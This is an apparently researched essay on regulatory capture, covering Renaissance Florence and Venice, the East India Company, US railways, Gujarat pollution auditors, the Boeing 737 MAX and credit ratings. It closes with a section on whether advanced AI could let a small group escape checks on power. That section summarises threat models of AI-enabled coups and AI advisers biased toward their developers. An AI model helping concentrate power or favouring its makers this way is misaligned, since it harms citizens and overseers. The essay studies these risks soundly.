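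Cosimo de' Medici led the government of Florence for only three two-month terms. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, describe him as a sphinx who hardly ever gave a public speech and usually ended a meeting by promising to look into the matter. Foreign princes still came to his house to negotiate, which annoyed the officials they bypassed. Padgett and Ansell explain his power by mapping the marriages, loans, business partnerships and friendships among the leading families. The Medici connected groups that had few other links with one another, so those groups found it hard to act together without him. Padgett and Ansell doubt that he planned any of this from the start, and think he noticed what his network could do only during the war with Milan.

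His influence shows up in the records of the draws from 1393 to 1479, which Belloc and colleagues analysed. Before 1427, a man's surname made little difference to how often he was drawn. Afterwards, every family that was drawn unusually often and whose loyalties historians know belonged to the Medici faction.

But the number of families in office did not shrink. About a fifth of the seats in the thirty years after 1427 went to 145 families that had not held a top office since at least 1393. Many of them were rich, newly taxed and glad to be included. Anyone who judged the republic by how widely it shared its offices would have thought it was becoming more open.

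Office also seems to have become more profitable. Before 1427, each extra term went with a rise of about one place in a wealth ranking from 1 to 100, but the link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues looked only at differences due to chance in the draw for office. For terms held between 1457 and 1479, the rise was about four and a half places. They can't test the later figure this way because the draw was no longer fair, and men who would have grown richer anyway may have got more terms. Interest payments are better evidence. Before the Medici took over, the republic paid lenders of all factions about the same rate, but afterwards it paid Medici supporters significantly more.

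The old institutions still had enough formal power to challenge Cosimo. According to a Reviews in History review of John Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*, the legislative councils, in which shopkeepers, artisans and minor professionals had the main voice, refused to renew the electoral controls between 1454 and 1458 and sacked the city's chancellor, a friend of Cosimo's. Cosimo waited until the king of Aragon died, so that no foreign army could come to the councils' aid, and then restored his position. His son Piero survived another challenge in 1465 and 1466.

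The regime fell in 1494, when the family bank was failing and a later Piero de' Medici mishandled a French invasion. The city set up a Great Council of more than 3,000 members, open to anyone who had been in the draw for the top offices and whose own name, or a close relative's, had been drawn. Some members must have owed their places to the Medici, who had regularly added new families' names to the bags. *For reasons of state* (2012) quotes the apothecary Luca Landucci, who recalled that people greeted the first government free of Medici controls "with sweet happiness".

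Historians disagree about how much changed. Rubinstein thought the leading families kept a decisive voice after 1494. Najemy thinks they created the council because they feared the middling citizens, who then took control of its elections. The council lasted only eighteen years. Spanish troops helped the Medici back into power in 1512, and after one more short-lived republic they ruled as dukes.

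### Venice closes its council

Venetian merchants also gained power through wealth, but at first they used it to restrain their ruler. Puga and Trefler (2013), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, trace these restraints to the growth of long-distance trade from the late tenth century. Venice elected its ruler, the doge, but in practice the office had become hereditary. As trade grew, more people were important enough to endorse the doge's official documents. One document from 960 has 65 endorsers and another from 982 has 128, and many came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions. Merchants ended hereditary rule in 1032 and in 1172 established a parliament, later known as the Great Council, which came to monitor most of what the doge did.

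Trade also kept producing newly rich families. Under a contract called the *colleganza*, an investor could fund a voyage and risk only the sum invested. This let merchants with no capital of their own go to sea and share the profit. Some became wealthy enough to enter politics.

Between 1297 and 1323, Venice's Great Council made its membership hereditary. Puga and Trefler's data on 8,178 council members from 1261 to 1296 suggest that the wealthiest established families, who had been losing seats to newcomers, were behind the change. Puga and Trefler argue that these families avoided a revolt by letting many of the newly rich join before closing membership to others. The council more than doubled in size in the early years of the closure, then reserved the most profitable trade for its own members.

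Surviving contracts fit this account. After the closure, the *colleganza* became a tool of the nobility, especially its most powerful members. Puga and Trefler also studied 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599. The families that dominated the most lucrative trade, in state-sponsored galley convoys, were also at the centre of the marriage network. They were largely the same families that had dominated the council before 1297.

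The trade restrictions make it hard to believe the older view that Venice's nobles governed unselfishly for everyone and that the closure changed little. But the nobles may have wanted to prevent feuds between clans as well as protect their profits, a question Puga and Trefler mostly leave to other historians.

Venice never reversed the closure in the nearly five centuries before Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. Throughout that time the council continued to restrain the doge effectively, but nobody outside the nobility could oversee the council. The Federal Farmer feared a similar result when men of the same kind fill every office.

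### The East India Company and Parliament

The East India Company held a monopoly on English trade with Asia under a royal charter of 1600. Ministers and Parliament decided whether to renew its privileges, so the company had good reason to seek their favor. In 1695 the House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, a leading minister, for taking money to help the company get a new charter. The case lapsed after an important witness left the country.

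In 1765 the East India Company gained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. Two years later it agreed to pay the British government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a share in revenues they might otherwise have questioned. Employees came home with fortunes and bought seats in the House of Commons and shares in the company. The shares let them vote for the directors who were responsible for disciplining its staff. The people of Bengal, who had the most to complain about, had no vote in parliamentary or company elections.

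By 1772 a terrible famine, military costs and a credit crisis had left the company unable to pay its debts, and it asked the government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which came with a loan of £1.4 million. The act put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, banned officials from accepting presents, and made the directors show ministers their letters about revenue and military affairs. But ministers who disliked what they read still had little power to give orders, and the new council soon split into factions.

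In 1783, Charles James Fox proposed a much stronger measure, under which a board of commissioners chosen by Parliament would run the company. His opponents said that this would let his own party hand out all the jobs in India and use them to control Parliament. Their concern was reasonable, given what Walpole had done with far fewer jobs. The company and George III also helped them, and the king let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it and the king dismissed the government.

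William Pitt's India Act of 1784 left appointments and trade with the company but created a Board of Control in London that could direct its political and military decisions. The board's independence was soon in doubt. In 1785 Edmund Burke accused it of ordering payment of an Indian prince's supposed debts to British creditors without checking whether the debts were real. He claimed that one creditor, Paul Benfield, had put eight members into the previous Parliament, including himself.

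Burke also led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for extortion and abuse of power, with Cicero's speeches against Verres in mind. Much of his information came from Philip Francis, who had served on Hastings's council, hated him and once fought a duel with him. The trial opened to great crowds in 1788 and ended in 1795 with an acquittal. Burke may well have exaggerated Hastings's guilt, so the verdict does not prove that the Lords were captured. But the trial shows that impeachment is a weak routine check, since it took seven years to judge one man and most of the public lost interest long before the end.

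Less dramatic measures probably did more to change conduct. From 1786 the new governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, raised officials' salaries and barred revenue collectors from trading privately. Parliament took away most of the company's trading monopoly in India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833, and the Crown took over its government in 1858. British institutions had regained control of the company, but Indians gained far less because the officials who now governed them answered to voters in Britain.

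### American railways, oil and campaign money

In the 1880s, many American farmers could reach their market by only one railway and had to pay what it charged. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate journeys across their borders, Congress passed a law in 1887 creating the Interstate Commerce Commission. The law required rates to be "reasonable and just" and banned secret discounts, which large shippers such as Standard Oil had used to undercut their rivals.

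The railways fought the commission in the courts. They sometimes held back evidence at its hearings and produced it on appeal, so that its decisions looked careless. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission could not set future rates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became attorney general, had advised the head of one railway not to seek the commission's abolition. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

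That began to change after 1900. Ida Tarbell's articles in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904 explained to a mass readership how Standard Oil had used railway discounts to take over most of the country's oil refining. In 1906 Congress let the commission set maximum rates and inspect the railways' books. Federal lawyers sued Standard Oil the same year, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. John D. Rockefeller, the company's founder, kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer than before.

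Campaign money became an issue in 1905, when a New York inquiry found that life insurers had given policyholders' money to Theodore Roosevelt's presidential campaign. Roosevelt then supported a ban, and in 1907 Congress prohibited corporations from contributing to federal campaigns. But Congress created no agency to enforce the law, and executives could still give their own money. Publicity was sometimes more effective. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst released letters showing that Standard Oil had paid Senator Joseph Foraker, whose Senate career soon ended.

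Private wealth could still do things that the government could not. During the panic of 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan locked a group of financiers in his library until they agreed to rescue failing institutions. The Stone Center (2024) compares this to Cosimo's loans to Florence. Many people thanked Morgan, but the rescue also made them wonder what else he could do, and in 1912 Congress began investigating the "money trust". Unlike Florence, which had continued to rely on its banker, the United States created a central bank in 1913.

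Historians and economists still argue about whom the railway reforms served. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that railway managers wanted federal regulation because they could not stop price wars by themselves. The 1903 law that strengthened the ban on discounts supports his argument, since railways backed it and stood to save money. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued almost the opposite, blaming the commission for siding with shippers and depriving the railways of investment. In 1911 the commission did refuse the general rate increases that large groups of railways had requested.

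Each could be right about a different law, since many railways welcomed the 1903 act and fought the 1906 one. Treating the reforms as a single programme, captured or not, hides that difference. The commission's independence may not have lasted. Congress gave it power over trucking in 1935, and it then spent decades limiting competition in freight, the sort of conduct Stigler had in mind when he wrote about regulation.

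### What recovery seems to have needed

| Case | Overseer and overseen | How control was lost | What reversed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 149–59 BC | Juries over provincial governors | Jurors shared interests with governors, then with tax collectors | Rivalry between classes, a public trial, mixed juries | Partial; bribery continued |
| Florence, 1434–1512 | Rotating officials and councils over leading families | The Medici controlled the names in the draw | A failing bank, a French invasion, divided elites | A broader republic for 18 years |
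| Venice, 1297–1797 | Great Council over the doge; citizens over the council | Rich families made seats hereditary and let in likely opponents | Nothing | The doge stayed in check, the nobility did not |
| East India Company, 1765–1858 | Parliament and shareholders over the company | Payments to the Treasury, purchased seats and shares | The company's debts, party rivalry, ministerial control | Lasting control from Britain, none by Indians |
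| United States, 1887–1911 | Commission, courts and Congress over railways and Standard Oil | Court rulings, withheld evidence, campaign money | Shippers, journalists, new federal powers | Real gains, with later capture in dispute |

Wherever an overseer recovered, even briefly, some powerful people had their own reasons to want it. Equestrians wanted the senators' seats on juries, Fox's party wanted control of India, and American shippers wanted cheaper freight. The risk is that such people then use the overseer for themselves, as Rome's equestrians did with the court after breaking the senators' hold on it. In Venice, the newcomers who might have led a revolt accepted hereditary seats instead, and the people still outside lost their richest allies.

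Publicity helped when someone had the power to act on it. Cicero addressed a jury that feared losing its position, and Tarbell's readers could vote. In Florence, most politically active citizens knew who ran the city, but for sixty years that knowledge helped them little.

Most of the recoveries also depended on a source of power that the dominant group did not control. Sometimes this was an army, as in Florence, but more often it was money. The British government oversaw the company poorly while relying partly on its payments, but could set conditions once the company needed a loan. The Medici lost their hold as their bank declined. Standard Oil could buy support in the Senate, but the federal government did not need its loans to pay soldiers.

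It also mattered whether the old body still existed. Parliament, Congress and Florence's councils kept formal powers through their weakest years, so reformers could revive them. The railways' lawsuits after 1887 resemble the model in which an elite spends more to offset a reform. By 1906 the lawsuits were no longer enough, perhaps because Congress had given the commission powers that the courts were less willing to take away.

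These five cases can't establish a rate of recovery. By a generous standard, four of them count as recoveries, but if recovery requires fifty years of independence, perhaps only Britain's does. The dates matter as much as the standard, since Florence looks like a success in 1500 and a failure in 1550. Even with three recoveries in five randomly chosen cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. These five are famous because they involved great fortunes, public trials or the fall of a state. An inspectorate that quietly came to serve one local firm, and stayed that way, is much less likely to have left records or attracted a historian.

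The list of conditions has a similar weakness. Rival elites exist in almost every country, so anyone who looks for them in a case of recovery will find some. A fair test would also include captured institutions that had rivals and publicity but did not recover, such as those of Florence in the 1450s. The Medici's opponents controlled the councils and had already voted down the electoral controls, but Cosimo outlasted them.

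## Can an overseer be independent of a firm that informs and pays it?

Historians seldom learn of an inspectorate that quietly serves one local firm, but researchers can detect an overseer's misreporting by repeating its measurements. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and then tested a reform. Their experiment is the clearest evidence on whether overseers report more honestly once they stop depending on the firms they oversee.

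### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimneys, and report to the state regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and some auditors charged as little as $200, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were inaccurate and hardly read them. The plants sued to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

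Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund also rewarded accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

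Late in the second year, the engineers also checked some plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. These auditors seem to have made up numbers, which the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model can't do.

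Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues also found that, about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The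 regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 percent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. The estimated drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

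The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, though something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence for the rechecks is weaker. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment, so the study doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough. Duflo and her colleagues doubt that any one change would have worked alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass part of it back to the plant. With rechecks but no random assignment, plants would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution.

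A two-year trial also can't show whether the engineers doing the rechecks would eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They later promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the study.

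### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

A competent outsider can measure the smoke from a chimney, but few people understand a new airliner's flight controls, and many of those who do work for the manufacturer. For more than fifty years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has therefore authorised manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf that designs meet the safety rules. In 2005 the FAA created a system that gave manufacturers more say in choosing these employees, so Boeing paid and largely selected the engineers who represented the FAA.

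The FAA meant to delegate routine matters and keep new or safety-critical features for its own staff. On the Boeing 737 MAX it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS to correct their effect on the plane's handling. In some conditions MCAS pushed the nose down without a pilot's command, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

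*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what Boeing told the FAA. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but in 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

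In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about two problems that later contributed to both crashes, repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues at Boeing discounted the concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and some of the other omissions broke no rule either.

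Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The representatives felt some of this pressure too. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

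The committee's staff blame the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight", which they attribute to regulatory capture. They also say FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including in a dispute about a rudder cable on the MAX. If so, the problem went beyond the tasks the FAA had delegated.

Some of the evidence also fits honest error. The engineer in charge of the MAX project said he approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Offices inside the FAA communicated badly, and Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had followed the rules. The 2013 plan to avoid calling MCAS new is strong evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. The silence about the simulator test is harder to interpret, because some who knew about the test may not have realised how much it mattered.

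Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who represents it, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The law also forbids manufacturers to interfere with the representatives' work, and it limits what the FAA may delegate before checking a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing still pays the representatives. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' unit to reduce the risk of retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

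In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and began issuing them itself. During that period, a MAX left the factory without the bolts that should have held a panel in place, and the panel blew out in flight in January 2024. Government inspectors can miss faults too, especially ones hidden by the finished interior. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing start issuing the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

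### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, both investors and regulators relied on these judgements. Regulators, for example, let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Around 1970 the agencies began charging the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt, probably in part because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An issuer wants a high rating because it can then borrow more cheaply, and it can choose which agency to hire.

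The economist Lawrence White argues that this arrangement caused limited trouble for about three decades because thousands of companies and governments issued bonds, so losing almost any one of them would do an agency little harm. But a handful of investment banks assembled most of the securities built from home loans, and each brought the agencies a lot of profitable business that it could take elsewhere. A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay in full only for the rating it used.

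The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. This shows that the ratings were badly wrong, but not that fees were the cause. Many people who did not sell ratings also did not expect house prices to fall nationwide.

Better evidence comes from comparing raters with different incentives, and Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that did this. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are claims on the payments from a pool of debts. The team that monitored these products was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that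 investors paid. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A modelling mistake shared by all the raters would not easily explain that pattern.

Making investors pay for ratings again might not remove the bias. A fund manager whose rules allow only highly rated bonds may welcome a generous rating, because it lets him buy a riskier bond that pays more interest.

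Reformers mostly let issuers keep choosing and paying the rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront, so they lost less money by giving an unwelcome opinion. Federal law later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the firms they rated.

### The case for relying on insiders

Aviation authorities around the world delegate work to manufacturers because they can't employ every expert, and the person who best understands a new flight computer is often someone who helped to build it. If the FAA refused to delegate, it would need far more engineers and would still have to get much of its information from Boeing.

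Flying also became very safe while the FAA delegated. In August 2018 the agency reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in twenty years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, while the country had more than ten million flights a year. The acting head of the FAA cited this record in May 2019, after both MAX crashes. The record didn't include those crashes because both planes belonged to foreign airlines.

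This record is good evidence that delegation and safety can go together, but better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control could also explain the safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks that past success made Boeing and the FAA complacent. But its staff investigated delegation only at Boeing, so their findings don't show that other manufacturers' representatives were under the same pressure.

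Manufacturers have their own reasons to want safe planes. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing many times what it would have owed Southwest. But that cost came years later and had seemed unlikely. The project's deadlines were much closer, and its managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the next one.

### Who selects, pays, verifies and dismisses?

To judge how far a delegated overseer depends on the firm, it helps to ask who selects the overseer, who pays, who verifies the work and who can dismiss the overseer.

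| Arrangement | Selects | Pays | Verifies | Can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | The plant; the regulator on paper |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers | The regulator |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing's information | Boeing as employer; the FAA by withdrawing authority |
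| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | The issuing bank | The issuing bank | Hardly anyone until borrowers defaulted | The issuing bank, by going elsewhere |

The firm had the advantage on nearly every question in the three arrangements that failed and on none in the one that succeeded, so comparing them can't show which question matters most. Aviation's long safety record suggests that payment by the firm doesn't have to ruin oversight, since manufacturers paid the FAA's representatives throughout.

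Verification works well when someone can discover the truth quickly and the overseer makes many similar judgements. Suppose a Gujarat auditor invents the readings for 15 plants, and each plant has an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck. His chance of escaping every recheck is 0.8 to the 15th power, or about 3.5 percent. But a rating may take years to prove wrong, and a rare software fault may appear only in a crash. In 2017 unions representing FAA staff warned that checks made after a plane's approval were unlikely to find unsafe features.

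Random rechecks would have done little about MCAS unless the engineers making them knew what to test. The FAA needed the simulator result, which it could have got by running the test itself or by having a representative who was willing to report it. For this kind of work, a duty to disclose and protection from retaliation may help more than changing who pays. In Gujarat, the auditors could collect their own information once somebody paid them enough, which made independence much easier to achieve.

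The power to dismiss an overseer helps only if the regulator can manage without that overseer. Gujarat had more willing auditors than the experiment needed, but the FAA had far less choice. In 2015 it settled a series of enforcement cases against Boeing, some of them about representatives who had promoted the company's interests instead of the FAA's. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, which was small compared with its gross profits of more than $80 billion between 2010 and 2015. The FAA could have threatened to withdraw Boeing's authority to certify its own designs, but it didn't have the staff to take over the work.

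## Would advanced AI remove the limits on concentrated power?

The FAA had little control over Boeing because it needed Boeing's engineers. Powerful people depend on others too. Harrington's king could use only the soldiers his nobles were willing to feed, and Boeing's executives could not build an airliner by themselves. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think this dependence limits concentrated power more than any law does, and that AI systems able to do most human work could end that dependence.

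### The argument from replaceable cooperation

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and companies need many people to cooperate with them.
2. Those people can refuse, which gives citizens and overseers leverage.
3. Advanced AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.
4. Whoever controls the best AI systems could therefore escape the checks on their power, perhaps without breaking a law.

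Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that heads of state have needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, while company leaders have needed boards and senior executives. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates how many people large undertakings need with the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million to run.

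Employees can stop an order by refusing it, or they can report it to an overseer. Citizens have leverage as workers and taxpayers. A government gains when its people are healthy and productive, because they pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies supplied most of the revenue, the government would lose this selfish reason to look after its people.

Advanced AI could remove these limits without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar said she did not expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. She imagined a society where nobody has a job and election candidates compete to offer the best state payments. In her scenario, biased AI systems built by large technology companies help the parties choose those candidates, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences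 what voters believe.

Hadshar's scenario resembles the captured democracy of Acemoglu and Robinson, in which elections survive but the economic rules favour an elite. Automation would weaken the workers in their model by making strikes pointless. It would also let the elite buy more power with each dollar. Today, a billionaire who wants a thousand people to do something has to find, persuade and manage them. Hadshar points out that he could instead copy an AI system, if he had the computers to run it.

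She also said that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power seen in history. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, calls the collapse of democratic institutions under AI-driven concentration of power a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very damaging.

### How often do people refuse?

Powerful people sometimes need less help than the argument assumes. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A small force can seize an office if no one else intervenes. Running a country afterwards takes many more people, but most of them obey for pay or out of habit or fear. In Florence, most politically active citizens knew that the Medici controlled the government, and they went along with it for most of sixty years. At Boeing, the engineer who worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor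 data never told the FAA.

People therefore use their power to refuse less often than the argument may suggest. It can still matter, because rulers may never give orders they expect officials to refuse. If a country automated its civil service, it would lose this protection, and people wouldn't notice because nobody can count the orders that rulers decided not to give.

### How much of the work can AI do?

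Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of labour, they gave the same chance by 2116. 80,000 Hours cites both figures and thinks large effects could come much sooner than either date.

The automation of AI research matters most to the argument because it might let one developer leave its rivals behind. AI that did research well would build better AI, which would then do even better research. 80,000 Hours thinks the resulting lead could last, but accepts that this feedback may be weak, or may fade and let rivals catch up. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher saw a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years after human-level AI.

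AI has improved very quickly on tests. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, report that scores on a set of competition-level mathematics problems rose from 6.9 percent in 2021 to 84.3 percent in 2023. Results at work are more mixed. The paper also describes a field experiment with more than 750 management consultants, in which AI raised the number of tasks they completed by about 12 percent and the quality of their work by more than 40 percent, but could make them worse at tasks beyond its abilities. The consultants were still doing the job, though later systems may require less human work.

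Shortages of electricity and chips could also slow a runaway acceleration. Bullock and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch, a research group that studies AI progress. It found that developers could probably train models with 10,000 times as much computing by 2030, and that power supply and chip manufacturing were the most immediate constraints. Faster research would not by itself build power stations, but it might get more out of existing chips. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, and automated research could speed this up.

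Partial automation could even give the remaining workers more power. If AI does 95 percent of the work on a project and 50 engineers do the rest, any group of engineers the project can't do without could stop it by refusing to work. 80,000 Hours accepts that human labour could become more valuable in this way, at least for a while. However, a company can afford to make 50 people rich, but not 100,000. Replacing most of a workforce may therefore weaken this check long before AI can replace everyone.

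### Rivals, excluded elites and chips

Rival developers are the most obvious obstacle to anyone who hopes to use AI to escape all checks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if AI improves gradually, it will spread across borders and other countries will keep up even without the best systems. A country could gain a decisive military advantage only through a sudden leap, and rivals who saw the leap coming would have reason to interfere.

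Achieving dominance through economic growth looks just as hard. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 percent. 80,000 Hours thinks a country or company trying to outgrow everyone else would have to start with more than half of the world's income, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading.

Foreign rivals do little to protect citizens from abuses of power in their own country. Katzke and Futerman point out that if an AI system could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. Rival companies may compete for customers and still all want weak oversight, much as the Federal Farmer expected rich men in two legislative chambers to have the same interests.

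Many powerful people would lose if a handful of others no longer needed them. Generals, judges, other companies' executives and most of the rich would have good reason to resist, and captured institutions have usually recovered when some powerful people had their own reasons to want it. Such resistance can fail, as it did in Venice, where the leading families gave likely opponents seats in the council before closing it to everyone else. Elites also have to act while others still need them, and Machiavelli warned that few people recognise such a danger while it is easy to stop. 80,000 Hours worries that elites may be even slower to act if they rely on AI advisers that favour their developers.

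AI labour also has physical limits. Harrington called an army a beast with a great belly that must be fed, and AI systems similarly need chips, data centres and electricity. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. These companies could refuse to supply someone who was trying to seize control, but a would-be oligarch who owned or influenced them would need far fewer other allies.

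Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an outcome in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up, and existing governments cope without much trouble. The evidence so far does not rule this out. But this outcome depends on supply chains and rivalries staying roughly as they are, and people with a great deal to gain will try to change them.

### Overseers with AI of their own

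Gujarat's regulator hardly read the pollution audits it required. An AI system could have read them all and flagged the suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit. If overseers gain as much from AI as the companies they oversee, AI won't necessarily change the balance of power between them.

Bullock and colleagues think AI could make governments either too strong or too weak. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state that can watch and control everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern private groups that have better AI. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock writes that bad actors will outmanoeuvre officials who adopt AI too slowly, while officials who adopt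 it too fast and with too few safeguards may create a surveillance state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will break up or retreat to a few basic functions.

An agency that replaces its inspectors with software may catch more violations by companies, but it also loses people who could have refused an unlawful order from a minister. Losing them can make the agency itself harder to restrain.

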